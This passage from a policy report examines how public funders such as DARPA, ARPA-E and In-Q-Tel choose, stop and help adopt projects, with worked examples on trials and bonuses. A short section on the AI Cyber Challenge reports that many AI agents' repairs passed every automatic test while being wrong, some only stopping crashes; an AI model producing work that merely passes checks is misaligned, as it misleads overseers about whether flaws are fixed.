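All seven teams released their code, but it was not easy to use. In March 2026, Chin, Kim and colleagues wrote in *OSS-CRS* that the systems were "largely unusable outside their original teams". The teams had built them for the contest's cloud computing setup, which the organizers had since shut down. Team Atlanta's system needed more than 20 virtual machines. The verdict is a little harsh, since some teams had released versions that could run on one computer, and Chin and colleagues were presenting their own solution. OSS-CRS is a common framework for running the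 systems on ordinary hardware, and the Open Source Security Foundation now hosts it.

Since the final, Team Atlanta has used OSS-CRS to find 25 flaws in 16 projects, of which maintainers have fixed nine. Fuzzing Brain has found 62 in 26 projects, and maintainers have fixed 36. This work benefits the public, but in both cases the people who built the system were running it. There is little evidence yet that maintainers, hospitals or software companies routinely use these systems on their own, which would be a better test of adoption. DARPA and ARPA-H set aside another $1.4 million in prizes to encourage such use.

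AI companies have also taken up the same problem. In June 2026, OpenAI launched Patch the Planet, a program to help open-source projects deal with flaws (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI's new Daybreak initiative will help open-source projects fend off bugs*). GitHub and Microsoft ran a pilot that reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six projects (Wolf and Cochran, 2026, *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*). Companies with strong models and a commercial interest in security would very likely have done something like this without DARPA, but the challenge may still have helped them. Two of OSS-CRS's developers work at Microsoft, though that alone does not show that the company's pilot drew on the contest.

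The challenge's most lasting result may be its evidence that automatic tests are not enough to check AI's work. When Zhang and colleagues had experts review repairs by two AI agents, 38 percent of one agent's and 46 percent of the other's were wrong even though they had passed every automatic test. Some stopped a program from crashing without removing the underlying flaw. A funder that scored teams by automatic tests alone would have counted all of the wrong repairs as successes.

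### AI fighter pilots

More recently, DARPA started its work on AI pilots with a cheap test between rival teams. In 2020, eight teams entered AI pilots in simulated dogfights, and the winner then beat an experienced Air Force pilot five to nothing. DARPA and the Air Force later tested AI in a specially built research aircraft. In July 2026, DARPA (2026) announced that an AI agent was controlling a modified F-16 from the regular fleet in flight tests, with a person supervising. Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge* reports that close-range mock dogfights are now routine for AI and that the next goal is combat between aircraft too far apart to see each other.

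It's too early to judge this effort, because successful test flights don't establish how useful the AI would be in combat. But the case that the work needed public money is stronger than it was for the assistant program. Few companies would train an AI to fly a fighter unless a government paid for it, and the Air Force is both a partner in the tests and the likely customer.

### How many programs reach users

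These cases are a small and unusually famous part of DARPA's work. The best attempt to look at the agency's programs more generally is *Key Factors Drive Transition of Technologies* (2015), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The GAO tried to determine how many of the 150 programs that DARPA successfully completed between fiscal years 2010 and 2014 had achieved transition, meaning that their technology went from a funded prototype into regular use. It could not do so because DARPA had defined and recorded transition too inconsistently.

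GAO instead examined ten programs chosen at random and identified four things that helped:

- military or commercial demand for the technology
- a link to a field in which DARPA had a sustained interest
- close work with the people who might use the result
- meeting clearly defined technical goals

The first two mattered most and were usually present when a program began, so a funder could look for them before spending much money. Ten programs are too few to establish causes, however. Close work with future users may help a technology succeed, but users are also more willing to work on something that already looks promising.

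GAO also found that DARPA treated transition as a secondary priority, gave managers little training in it, and did not regularly review the managers' plans for it. GAO recommended that DARPA improve in all three areas and share more technical data from completed programs. The Pentagon declined, arguing that DARPA already discussed transition throughout a program and that its tailored training suited managers who serve short terms. By 2018, DARPA planned no further action, and GAO closed the recommendations as not implemented.

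Ranka, a former manager, roughly estimates that five or ten of every hundred DARPA programs meet their goals and reach users. This is only one person's estimate, but it is a useful warning against assuming that most DARPA programs end like the Grand Challenge. Other Pentagon programs that GAO reviewed reported an average transition rate of over 70 percent. They mostly chose technologies that were already fairly mature, so their higher rate does not show that they were better run.

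The 2015 review is still the main public audit of how often DARPA's programs reach users, since a more recent GAO report examines how a Pentagon office oversees technology spending instead. But the 2015 review covers programs that ended before most of today's AI existed.

### What the critics say

DARPA's admirers tend to remember its successes and forget its failures. In a speech in May 2026, Winchell described Corona, the first American spy satellite program. Its first 13 flights failed or carried no payload, and the 14th took remarkable photographs of the Soviet Union. The story is a good argument for persistence, but people tell it because the 14th flight worked, and they rarely tell stories about programs that kept failing.

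A list of successes is also of little use without the number of attempts. An agency that can name 20 inventions that changed the world may have run 500 programs, with a success rate of 4 percent, or 5,000, with a rate of 0.4 percent. In the second case, it would have spent about ten times as much for the same result.

Even a full list of failures would not show what would have happened without DARPA, because there is no comparison case in which the Pentagon spent the same money more conventionally. Fuchs also points out in *ARPA* that ordinary measures of innovation do not fit a goal like preventing technological surprise.

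Winchell credits DARPA's $2 billion investment in AI, which began in 2018 and paid for 130 programs, with laying the groundwork for today's AI. One of Elliott's DARPA programs spent $10–12 million over four years on software that extracted causes and effects from text. Then large language models arrived, and an adapted one did the job at least as well on the first attempt. Elliott calls this a technical failure, because the program's plan had not accounted for how quickly the rest of the field would move. Both accounts could be accurate about different programs. But the main advances in language models came from company laboratories, so Winchell's claim needs much more evidence than the fact that DARPA's programs came first.

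Agencies that copy DARPA may also lack its most useful advantage. Elliott says that DARPA has a clear mission and "a built-in customer, one with very deep pockets". People who worked at a short-lived version for the Department of Homeland Security told Elliott that it had suffered from not having such a customer. The AI Cyber Challenge had a similar difficulty, even though DARPA ran it. The Air Force can buy an AI pilot, but no single customer buys security for open-source software, and many of the people who would have to use the winning systems are volunteers with no budget.

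John Paschkewitz and Dan Patt, two former DARPA program managers, argue that the United States does not need more agencies like DARPA. Good Science Project's *It's a DARPA-filled Week* summarizes their view that the country's real strategic advantage has been its ability to adopt and spread innovations, and that it has lost sight of this. Elliott's reply is mainly political. The country needs more research, and if Congress will fund an "ARPA" for education or transport more readily than ordinary grants, Elliott would accept the money. That may be a good reason to create one, but it does not answer the objection that what it produces may go unused.

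Paschkewitz and Patt's argument is especially strong for the kinds of AI that private companies already fund heavily. For other kinds of AI, a new agency would be most useful if a public body had already agreed to test the results and had money to buy them.

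## Stopping projects that are not working

DARPA cut the field in its AI Cyber Challenge from 42 teams to seven before the expensive final. Staged funding like this, where each payment depends on the results so far, gives the funder an abandonment option, the right to stop paying for a project once it looks unpromising. This option matters more to a funder that tolerates failure than to a cautious one, because a tolerant funder starts many more projects that will fail.

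### What a trial is worth

Each risky project in the earlier example cost $10 million and had a 5 percent chance of producing something worth $300 million, for an expected net gain of $5 million. Suppose the funder instead pays $2 million for a trial, then decides whether to pay the other $8 million. In the table, a winner is a project that would succeed if the funder paid for all of it.

| Trial | Winners that continue | Losers that continue | Average cost | Average value | Net gain per project |
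|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | $10.0 million | $15.0 million | $5.0 million |
| Perfect | 100% | 0% | $2.4 million | $15.0 million | $12.6 million |
| Fairly good | 80% | 10% | $3.1 million | $12.0 million | $8.9 million |
| Useless | 80% | 80% | $8.4 million | $12.0 million | $3.6 million |

With a perfect trial, the funder pays the first $2 million for every project but the remaining $8 million for only one in 20. Real trials make mistakes, but even one that misses a fifth of the winners and passes a tenth of the losers adds almost $4 million to the net gain. The useless trial is worse than no trial because it passes winners and losers at the same rate, so a funder that acts on it cancels a fifth of its projects at random.

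The savings can pay for more projects. With the fairly good trial, $100 million covers about 32 projects, up from ten without a trial. If the projects are independent, the chance of at least one success rises from 40 to 73 percent.

Once the trial is over, the $2 million is gone whatever the funder does, so the decision should depend only on future costs and returns. Paying $8 million for a chance at $300 million is worthwhile if the chance is above 2.7 percent. A project that fails the fairly good trial has about a 1 percent chance, so the funder should stop. A project that passes has a 30 percent chance, so the funder should continue even though the project will probably fail.

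A late trial is worth much less. If the fairly good trial cost $6 million and only $4 million remained to be spent, the net gain would be $5.5 million, barely more than with no trial. A trial can also do harm by rejecting too many winners. A trial that missed half of them would bring a net gain of $4.5 million, even if it passed only a tenth of the losers. This is a danger in AI because some methods work well only with a lot of data and computing power, and they can look hopeless in a small trial.

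### How ARPA-E changes and ends projects

Most public research funders leave a team alone after awarding a grant, but ARPA-E's staff can still change or end the project. *Know when to fold 'em* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2020) uses the agency's internal data to study these decisions. Staff changed projects often, especially their timelines, and responded more strongly to poor performance than to good performance. Projects that had their budget or timeline cut were less likely to produce early results than other projects that ended up about the same size.

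This is consistent with staff cutting the weaker projects. But a cut can also harm a project, for example if the team loses the engineer who was about to finish a prototype, and the comparison cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

ARPA-E extended projects more often than it cut them. The National Academies reported in 2017 that, on average, the agency had lengthened projects by half a year and added $200,000 to their budgets. According to Azoulay and colleagues, highly rated projects were likely to get more money, and projects that missed major milestones were far more likely than others to end early. ARPA-E ended only 25 of 440 completed projects early, or about 6 percent. An earlier count in Physics Today's *ARPA-E, a success by some measures, remains fragile* was similar, at 18 of the 362 projects funded by early 2014.

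Program directors rate every project each quarter. Green means the project is on track, yellow means it has missed milestones but can recover, and red means it has missed a critical milestone and may not recover. The National Academies calculated how often ratings changed from one quarter to the next.

| Rating this quarter | Red next quarter | Yellow next quarter | Green next quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
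| Red | 66% | 29% | 5% |
| Yellow | 8% | 71% | 21% |
| Green | 1% | 21% | 78% |

A project rated red had about a one-in-three chance of a better rating three months later, and some recovered after several red quarters in a row. ARPA-E has no rule that ends projects automatically. The National Academies saw an advantage in this, because a rule that ended projects after two consecutive red quarters could end a good project whose lead scientist had been ill.

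About 39 percent of projects had at least one red quarter, so ARPA-E let most of the projects that got into serious trouble continue. It is hard to judge whether that was too lenient. The fairly good trial in the example would stop 86 percent of projects, but ARPA-E's projects had already passed a demanding selection process. They are also small, so there may be little money left to save by the time a failure is clear. The most useful evidence would be what happened to the projects that continued after a red rating. If even a few of them produced something very valuable, that would justify the money spent on continuing them all.

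At least 45 percent of projects also had a milestone added or deleted along the way. A program director may drop a target that proved too ambitious, or set a harder one if the team is meeting its targets too easily. ARPA-E's database recorded additions and deletions but had no separate label for a change to an existing target, so an outsider cannot tell how often a project kept its green status because someone had made its target easier. A simple fix would be for the agency to keep the original target on file, along with the reason for the change.

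Ending a project is also unpleasant for the person who does it. In *Building a Culture of Risk-Taking* (Issues in Science and Technology), Jennifer Gerbi, ARPA-E's acting director from 2021 to 2023, points out that the project's leader may be the program director's peer, former employer or future employer. ARPA-E encourages program directors to end projects anyway by letting them move the money to more promising ones. This incentive is sensible because if the savings went back to the Treasury, the program director would anger the project's leader and gain nothing for the program.

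### Why governments keep paying

A soft budget constraint exists when a funder cannot carry out its threat to stop paying for failing projects. The Hungarian economist János Kornai introduced the term to describe state-owned companies that expected the government to cover their losses. Mathias Dewatripont and Eric Maskin showed in 1995 that the problem can arise even when nobody acts foolishly.

Suppose a team has spent $2 million on the vehicle finder and can now see that the software will cost another $8 million to finish and be worth only $9 million. The funder should pay, since it gets $9 million of value for $8 million, even though the project as a whole loses $1 million. A team that foresees this will apply even if it knows its idea is poor. Ignoring money already spent is the right rule for a single project, but a funder known to follow it will attract bad projects.

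A funder that cannot stop bad projects later will try harder to keep them out at the start. *Innovation and bureaucracy under soft and hard budget constraints* (Qian and Xu, 1998) uses this idea to explain why centrally planned economies relied on heavy bureaucratic screening. Screening keeps out some bad projects, but it also rejects promising ones and delays the rest. It works worst when nobody can judge an idea before trying it, which may help explain why planned economies did so badly in computers.

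If Qian and Xu are right, agencies require long application forms and repeated approvals partly because they have trouble stopping projects later. An agency that wants to make awards faster may first have to make it easier to end them.

Officials can also have personal reasons to continue a failing project. *Agency in Project Screening and Termination Decisions* (Bai and Wang, 1997) examines an official who chooses projects and later decides which to end. Ending a project suggests that the official chose badly. If superiors penalize bad choices to encourage careful selection, they also give the official a reason to hide those choices by continuing to fund the projects.

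A new official has no past choice to defend, so if this problem is common, projects should be more likely to end early after a change of official. About 70 percent of the ARPA-E projects that the National Academies examined had at least one change of program director, but these projects were not significantly more or less likely to end early. With so few early endings, the analysis could easily have missed an effect. It is also possible that ARPA-E's directors feel little need to hide failures, which is what a policy of tolerance is supposed to achieve.

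Political support makes large projects especially hard to stop. In *The Technology Pork Barrel* (1991), the economists Linda Cohen and Roger Noll examined six federal programs to commercialize new technology. One was the Clinch River Breeder Reactor in Tennessee, a nuclear plant that was supposed to produce more fuel than it used. The government's cost estimate rose from about $400 million in 1971 to about $700 million in 1972. President Carter tried to cancel the project in 1977, but Congress kept paying for it. By 1981 the government had spent about $1 billion, and the estimated total had passed $3 billion. Congress ended the project in 1983, and the reactor was never built.

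Cohen and Noll argue that a program is easiest to cancel while it consists of small research contracts. Once it starts paying for construction, companies and members of Congress have jobs and contracts to defend, and the program is also at its most expensive to continue. Of the six programs they studied, they judged only the one on communications satellites a clear success, and the government ended that one too.

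Most AI research awards resemble the early, cheap stage of such a program. Ten teams with $3 million each have little lobbying power, so their projects would be much easier to cancel than a government data center that brought thousands of construction jobs to one state.

Governments can also stop projects for reasons unrelated to their results. In April 2026 the Department of Energy told Congress that it had reviewed 2,271 projects and intended to keep or modify 1,951 of them. *What Exactly Does “Rescoping” Mean?*, by Boyea, Daly and colleagues, reports that the department had asked some teams to align their work with the administration's priorities, for example by cutting work on solar power. More than 300 projects that the department had ended earlier were not restored. Several of the article's writers used to work for the department.

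When a government ends projects because its priorities have changed, good projects are as likely to go as bad ones, and a team cannot protect itself by doing better work. The threat of such an ending can do harm even if the government never acts on it. Many of the department's clean-energy awards included a "termination for convenience" clause, which lets the government end an agreement even when the recipient has done nothing wrong. The Federation of American Scientists' *When Ambition Meets Reality* argues that officials kept the clause because it seemed safe, but that it made the projects more likely to fail. A funder that wants the option to stop a project would do better to state in advance which results will lead it to stop.

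### Paying for early bad news

A funder deciding whether to stop a project often relies on the project's team for information. For example, engineers building a system to detect vehicles may know months before a review that it cannot tell a tank from a truck. If they would lose the contract and gain nothing by admitting this, they have good reason to keep quiet and hope the problem goes away.

In *Is no news bad news?*, Levitt and Snyder (1997) model a team that chooses how hard to work, privately learns its project's chance of success, and then reports that chance to the funder. They find that a team should earn more for an honest warning than for saying nothing and failing, but less than for succeeding. This resembles Manso's contract, which sometimes pays for an early failure. But when the funder stops a project after a warning, nobody finds out whether it would have worked, so the funder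 can't tell whether it is paying a hardworking team with an unlucky idea or a team that did very little.

Their formulas show how expensive this can be. Suppose a finished project gains the funder $10 million if it succeeds and loses $10 million if it fails, before any bonus to the team. The project is worth finishing only if its chance of success is at least 50 percent. If the team works carelessly, that chance is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 percent. Careful work costs the team an extra $100,000 and raises the average chance from 50 to 67 percent, as if the team drew two such chances at random and kept the higher one. The table shows the cheapest bonuses that make careful work and honest reporting worthwhile for the team. A team that finishes its project and fails gets no bonus.

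| Funder's policy | Bonus for success | Bonus for an honest warning that ends the project | Average bonus | Funder's average gain after bonuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never stop | $600,000 | None | $400,000 | $2.93 million |
| Stop below a 50% chance | $1,200,000 | $600,000 | $850,000 | $3.32 million |
| Stop below a 40% chance | $926,000 | $370,000 | $637,000 | $3.44 million |

The ability to stop projects is valuable, but the funder does better to finish some that it expects to lose money on than to stop every project that falls below the break-even point. Rewarding the team for warnings weakens its reason to work carefully, so the funder also has to raise the bonus for success. Finishing some of these projects keeps the team's pay more closely tied to results.

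The funder can leave the decision to the team. A 40 percent chance of earning $926,000 is worth $370,000 on average, the same as the bonus for closing the project, so a team will choose to close whenever its chance is lower than 40 percent. But if the funder keeps the right to stop projects and can't commit to using it sparingly, it will be tempted to stop every project with less than a 50 percent chance of success. Levitt and Snyder show that such a funder is sometimes better off not asking for warnings.

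They support the model with anecdotes, which are better evidence of how the incentives work than of how large the effects are. One example is the independent auditor, who can report bad news freely because it reflects on someone else. DARPA gets a similar benefit when a separate group runs a program's tests. But independent tests can't fully replace warnings from the team, which may know about a problem long before the next test.

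### What a promise of patience costs

Some investors promise to keep funding a project even after an early failure. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2013), in *Innovation and the Financial Guillotine*, call this failure tolerance, although it goes well beyond not punishing people for failing. They argue that the promise makes founders more willing to try risky ideas but the investor less willing to fund the riskiest ones, because the investor has given up the option to abandon them.

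If a start-up offers investors the risky project from the example, an investor who commits the full $10 million needs two-thirds of the proceeds to break even, because a 5 percent chance of $300 million is worth $15 million. An investor who is free to stop after the fairly good trial needs only about a quarter. If the chance of success is 2 percent instead, the expected proceeds are only $6 million, so the investor who commits the full amount loses money on average even when promised all the proceeds. The investor who can stop breaks even with 61 percent. A start-up with the more radical project can therefore raise money only from an investor who is free to stop funding it.

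Founders dislike losing their funding, so investors may compete for them by promising patience. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf show that every investor may end up making this promise, leaving nobody to fund the most radical projects. They think this is more likely where failure carries more stigma, as it is thought to in parts of Europe and Japan. The pattern can reinforce itself, because a failed company is more embarrassing where investors rarely close one.

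This is consistent with Tian and Wang's finding that companies with more patient investors produced more patents. Those companies had already found an investor, whereas Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf are concerned with companies that never find one. In 2013, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf could cite only two recent studies as initial support for their argument.

A government can fund projects that no profit-seeking investor would, and Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf mention the Manhattan Project and the moon landing as examples. But if an agency with a fixed budget has promised $8 million to a project that fails its trial, it cannot spend that money on four more trials.

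An agency can avoid much of this harm by stopping failing projects but treating their researchers generously. It could give a team a few months' pay to finish its report, as HHMI gave scientists time to wind down their work, and tell the team it is welcome to apply again. Researchers who know they will be treated well if their project ends have less need for a guarantee that it will continue.

### When trials become cheap

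The option to abandon a project is more valuable when trials are cheaper. *Entrepreneurship and the Cost of Experimentation* (Ewens, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2013) examines what happened after Amazon began renting out computing power in the mid-2000s. New companies no longer had to buy expensive hardware, and the fixed cost of starting one fell by roughly a factor of ten.

Ewens and his coauthors compared venture capital investments made in 2001–05 with those made in 2006–10. In the industries that benefited most from rented computing, investors began to back younger founders who were less likely to have started a company before. Investors also put in less money and were much less likely to invest in the same company again. They were apparently running more trials and abandoning more of them. This suggests that investors respond to cheaper trials as the theory predicts, though it does not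 establish that the extra companies were good investments.

AI agents could do something similar for research on AI itself. An agent that can write software, train a small model and test it could do much of the work in a vehicle-finder trial. Suppose this reduced the cost of the fairly good trial from $2 million to $200,000. The net gain per project would rise from $8.9 million to $10.7 million, and $100 million would cover 78 projects instead of 32. The chance of at least one success would rise from 73 to 96 percent. The funder could also try stranger ideas, because the minimum chance of success that makes a project worth starting would fall from 1.2 percent to 0.4 percent. With no trial, it is 3.3 percent.

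Most of this benefit disappears if the cheap trial is less accurate. If it passed 30 percent of the losers instead of 10 percent, the net gain would be $9.2 million, hardly better than with the expensive trial. This is a concern because faulty AI repairs passed every automatic test in the study of the AI Cyber Challenge. Agents built on the same model might also keep rejecting the same good idea. A funder could let agents run the first trials and pay people to check the projects that pass, which would be only about one in seven with the fairly good trial.

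Funders also have a reason to stop some projects that are meeting all their milestones. In a fast-moving field, a general-purpose model may make a project unnecessary, as happened to Elliott's text-extraction program at DARPA. A program manager could check for this by running the program's own test on the best general-purpose model every few months. If that model does nearly as well as the team's software, spending the rest of the money will probably achieve very little.

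### Ending a whole line of research

By 1966, American agencies had spent about $20 million on machine translation, a branch of AI. That year a committee of experts, the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee, reported that machine translation was slower and less accurate than human translation and cost about twice as much. The committee saw no immediate prospect of useful machine translation, and the agencies cut their funding sharply.

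This was probably the right decision for most of the projects then under way, which relied largely on dictionaries and hand-written grammar rules. Machine translation became useful to the general public only decades later, after researchers began training systems on large collections of existing translations. That approach needed far more data and computing power than anyone had in 1966.

But the committee had recommended continued support for basic research on language and computers, and that field suffered too. Stopping a project saves the rest of its budget, but abandoning a whole field also removes the people who might notice when a new approach becomes possible. The agencies could have kept funding an occasional small trial of a different method. The committee could hardly have predicted which method would eventually work, since few people then were thinking of having computers learn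 from translated text.

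## How In-Q-Tel and other public investors get technology adopted

A project can pass every trial and still produce software that nobody uses. DARPA leaves most adoption work to others, but adoption is the main goal of In-Q-Tel, the nonprofit investor that works for the CIA and other agencies. In-Q-Tel usually backs start-ups that already have a commercial product or expect to have one soon. The biggest risk is often that an agency will not find the product useful or will not manage to adopt it.

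### From an agency's need to daily use

If an agency's analysts had time to examine only a tenth of their satellite photographs, In-Q-Tel would look for a company whose technology might help, such as one that counts cars in parking lots for retailers. In-Q-Tel looks into about 1,000 companies a year (German, 2025, *Meet the CIA-backed venture fund behind Palantir, Anduril*). Junior staff search magazines and newsletters for promising companies and cold-call them. Steve Bowsher, now the chief executive, introduced this system because an investor who considers only the companies that apply can miss better ones.

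In-Q-Tel's own technical staff then examine the product. German reports that the head of one company recalled a group of PhDs who spent two or three months in his office and raised questions that even Fortune 500 companies never had. Rubinson also lists checks on the company's finances and security. For the car counter, the staff might ask whether the company has enough money to finish the work and whether a foreign investor could get its code.

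In-Q-Tel's stake is small. Rubinson puts it at $250,000 to $500,000 for an equity investment and up to $5 million for an agreement to develop the technology.

People inside an agency then test the adapted product in a pilot. Twenty analysts might use the car counter on classified photographs for six months, while In-Q-Tel's staff explain the analysts' complaints to the company's engineers. If the agency then starts using the software permanently, In-Q-Tel counts that as an adoption.

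George Hoyem, an In-Q-Tel executive, said in a 2020 interview that 70 percent of its investments reached a pilot and that agencies adopted about half, according to Sherwood News' *These are the AI companies that the CIA is investing in*. He could have meant half of all investments or half of the pilots, which would be 35 percent of investments. Either figure is far above the 5 or 10 percent that a former manager estimated for DARPA's programs. But In-Q-Tel should be expected to do better, since most of its companies intend to sell to commercial customers anyway.

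If Hoyem's figures are right, most of In-Q-Tel's projects do not fail. It tolerates failure mainly by accepting poor financial returns and helping companies recover from bad test results.

### Why it counts adoptions instead of profit

Bowsher told German that making money is welcome but is not the primary goal. In-Q-Tel's internal measure is "pilots and adoptions".

An investor judged by profit would look for companies with the largest markets, and private investors want those companies too. But In-Q-Tel can back a company that will only ever sell a modest number of products. Bounce Imaging, for example, makes a ball covered with cameras that a soldier can throw into a room before entering it. Each ball costs more than $5,000, so it is unlikely to have a big consumer market. In-Q-Tel invested in 2018, when the company was doing about $1 million of business a year. In 2025 its chief executive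 expected $15 million, and said that the Defense Department would have nearly 1,000 of its systems by the end of the year. The company is small by venture capital standards, but it may be very useful to soldiers.

Counts of pilots and adoptions can mislead. An agency can agree to a pilot out of politeness and then forget about it. An adoption might mean that an entire agency depends on a product or that one office has three licenses. And if In-Q-Tel's staff are judged by adoptions, they have a reason to choose products that are easy to adopt, even if those products make little difference. Counting how many people still use a product two years later, and for how much of their work, would be more informative.

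Measures of profit and adoption leave out what an agency learns from companies that fail. In-Q-Tel's founders modeled it on the investment groups of companies such as Intel and Disney (Smith, 2014, *In-Q-Tel, Strategic Investor for the CIA*). Companies like these invest partly to learn about new technology. Zhang (2025), in *From Failure to Innovation*, found that such companies were more likely to cite a failed start-up's patents when the patents covered technology that was new to them. In-Q-Tel also writes reports for the agencies on start-ups, including ones it decides not to back. A CIA science director once told In-Q-Tel that part of its value to him was "no surprises", because he could say it had briefed him on a new technology six months earlier.

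### The balloon that tore apart

Altaeros, a start-up that In-Q-Tel backed, built a communications antenna carried by a tethered balloon. Balloons like this normally need a crew day and night to watch the weather and keep them in the air, but the Altaeros model could fly itself. An undisclosed government agency was interested because it was spending millions of dollars on a less capable system.

Agency officials and In-Q-Tel staff watched a demonstration at an old mining site, where the balloon ripped apart in the air. The deal might easily have ended there, but Altaeros was willing to keep spending money on the design. The agency suggested that the company buy stronger fabric from one of the US military's two suppliers instead of trying to make everything itself. Yan Zheng, In-Q-Tel's chief of staff, told German that the company did so "and it worked".

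The failed demonstration was useful because everyone could see which part had broken, and the customer knew where to get a better one. A supplier bound by fixed requirements would probably have had to fix the balloon alone, and might have lost the contract before it could. But the story comes from In-Q-Tel, and Zheng did not say whether the agency later adopted the balloon.

A government user could rescue a failed AI demonstration in much the same way. Suppose the car counter does badly on photographs taken at dawn, when shadows are long. The analysts would probably notice the pattern quickly and could give the company thousands of dawn photographs it could not get elsewhere. But AI failures are often harder to see than a torn balloon. If the software misses a tenth of the vehicles, a demonstration may look successful unless someone has counted them by hand.

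### What the evaluations found

The best-known independent evaluation of In-Q-Tel dates from 2001, when the firm was two years old. Congress had required a review, and the CIA chose Business Executives for National Security, a nonprofit group of business leaders, to conduct it. Thirty members took part, many from venture capital firms and investment banks. *Washington Goes to Sand Hill Road* (Osama, 2008) quotes the panel's preface, in which many members admitted that they had been skeptical at first, wondering why a taxpayer-funded body should compete with private investors and even whether it was legal.

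The panel recommended that In-Q-Tel continue, because its "potential advantage to the CIA outweighs the risk". By then In-Q-Tel had received about $81 million from the CIA, reviewed 750 business plans, invested in nearly two dozen companies and brought three products to a pilot. The panel's chairman said it would take another two or three years to judge the investments.

The panel mostly criticized the CIA, which was bad at using what In-Q-Tel found. Government Executive's *CIA startup technology firm gets cautious thumbs-up* reports that new information technology had to go through six boards and 130 steps before the agency accepted it. Some offices resented losing part of their budgets to In-Q-Tel, and analysts learned more about In-Q-Tel from the news than from their own agency. The CIA had also never worked out its technology needs as a whole before giving In-Q-Tel a list of problems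 to solve. These conditions would have made it hard to get much adopted, however well In-Q-Tel invested.

The panel also found that two successive sets of performance measures had become outdated as In-Q-Tel changed. It proposed judging In-Q-Tel by how much it sped up adoption and by its progress toward supporting itself. In-Q-Tel has not become self-supporting. Sherwood News calculated from its tax returns that, without government grants, it would have made a loss in 12 of 13 years, although its net assets grew from about $100 million in 2011 to $930 million at the end of 2023. That is not necessarily a failure, since an investor that backs companies with small markets to serve its agencies should not expect to fund itself from its profits.

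For *Government Venture Capital* (2004), Michael Belko, an Air Force captain, interviewed the managers of 13 companies that In-Q-Tel had backed. He concluded that In-Q-Tel had connected the intelligence agencies with companies that were not looking for government customers, or that had a useful product but could not find the right users. The managers valued In-Q-Tel's money, its contacts and its technical approval of their products.

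Belko's interviews are useful evidence of how In-Q-Tel helps companies, but weak evidence of how often it does. In-Q-Tel's staff helped to arrange the interviews, and managers who hoped for more government business had a reason to avoid criticizing it. Belko also did not interview anyone from companies that In-Q-Tel had turned down.

Other agencies copied In-Q-Tel's model before there was much evidence that it worked. The Army set up a venture fund in 2003 and NASA set one up in 2006. Osama, who had been on the team that helped propose the Army's fund, wrote in 2008 that there was "little or no evidence" of the funds' benefits. By then, the White House budget office had decided to stop paying for NASA's fund, barely a year after it began.

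*From D.C. to VC* (Eliet-Doillet, 2025) examines former officials, some of them from In-Q-Tel, who joined private venture capital firms. Start-ups with such a person as lead investor or on the board won nearly $1 million more in federal awards over five years and were 8 percentage points more likely to raise further funding. To test whether the officials caused these gains, Eliet-Doillet used the 2019 government shutdown, which pushed some officials to look for other jobs for reasons unrelated to any start-up.

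Nearly all of the gain in awards came from companies that the firms added after hiring a former official. So the officials seem to have helped mainly by recognizing which companies would suit the government, and much less by coaching companies already in the portfolio. If the same is true of In-Q-Tel, its search and vetting may matter more than rescues like the one at Altaeros. But In-Q-Tel can bring an agency's staff to the test site, which a private firm usually can't.

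The Pentagon has tried to address the weakness that the 2001 panel found at the CIA. Under an agreement announced in October 2026, In-Q-Tel will look for and vet technology in six areas, including applied AI, and the Pentagon will find an office to sponsor each product that passes. *Pentagon's Critical Technologies Office Partners With In-Q-Tel to Speed Tech to Warfighters* (2026) gives the goal as getting prototypes into battlefield evaluations within 12 months. Naming a sponsor early is a good idea because a successful pilot may otherwise have no one with the money or authority to continue it. It is too early to know whether the sponsors will buy anything.

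### What secrecy hides

In-Q-Tel receives about $100 million a year from the government but does not disclose the total cost of its more than 850 investments. Fortune used 25 years of tax filings to estimate that the total was at least $1.8 billion, but In-Q-Tel declined to discuss the figure. Some of the companies it has invested in are secret, and even the known ones often can't name their customers. The head of the company that makes the Molar Mic, a tiny radio that fits over a back tooth, told German that there was "no way" it would exist without In-Q-Tel, but would not say who was buying it.

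The most important missing numbers are the rates of failure and adoption. To calculate them, an outsider would need a full list of investments showing whether each led to a pilot, whether an agency adopted the product and how long people used it. Without that list, outsiders cannot check Hoyem's claim that agencies adopt about half. Smith said in a 2014 presentation that more than 70 percent of 225 companies had reached a pilot, which agrees with Hoyem, but both figures come from In-Q-Tel's representatives or its own records.

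Secrecy also makes it harder to investigate conflicts of interest. In 2016 the Wall Street Journal found connections between In-Q-Tel's trustees and the boards of companies it had funded. Such connections are hard to avoid if an investor wants trustees who know the industry. But outsiders can't compare the companies In-Q-Tel funded with the ones it rejected, so they can't tell whether the connections affected its choices.

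Without naming any company or agency, In-Q-Tel could publish yearly totals for investments, pilots, adoptions and products still in use after two years. Auditors with security clearances could check the totals against classified records. A foreign intelligence service would learn very little from knowing that agencies had adopted 23 of 55 products.

### Why private money does not prove additionality

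In-Q-Tel has said private investors usually put in around $40 for every dollar it invests in a company. Earlier claimed figures were much lower. In 2001, an executive of the group that reviewed In-Q-Tel said each dollar produced $2.15 in value because of other people's investments, and in 2014 Smith put the private money at $11 per dollar.

Only the part of that money that companies would not have raised anyway counts as additional. Suppose In-Q-Tel puts $500,000 into the car-counting company and private investors put in $20 million, a ratio of 40 to 1. The table shows how much of the private money is additional under different assumptions about what those investors would have done without In-Q-Tel.

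| Private money without In-Q-Tel | Additional private money | Additional private money per public dollar |
|---|---|---|
| None | $20 million | $40 |
| $15 million | $5 million | $10 |
| $20 million | None | $0 |
| $20.5 million | $500,000 less | $1 less |

In the last row, In-Q-Tel crowds out private investors by taking a share they would have bought. The published ratio is 40 to 1 in every row. It would rise to about 80 to 1 if In-Q-Tel invested only $250,000 in the same company, although a smaller investment would presumably have less influence. The ratio may have grown since 2001 simply because venture capital deals are bigger.

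Some private investors follow In-Q-Tel. Paul Kwan of General Catalyst, a large venture capital firm, told German that his firm had noticed some of In-Q-Tel's early choices and invested alongside it. He credited In-Q-Tel's technical vetting. The Jerusalem Post's *CIA-backed investor helped top German drones firm break into US* reports that an executive at a German drone company told Reuters in August 2026 that In-Q-Tel and other US investors had helped the company win work with the CIA and FBI. Statements like these make it likely that In-Q-Tel has some effect, but they can't establish its average effect. The private money that followed ARPA-E's awards couldn't establish ARPA-E's average effect either.

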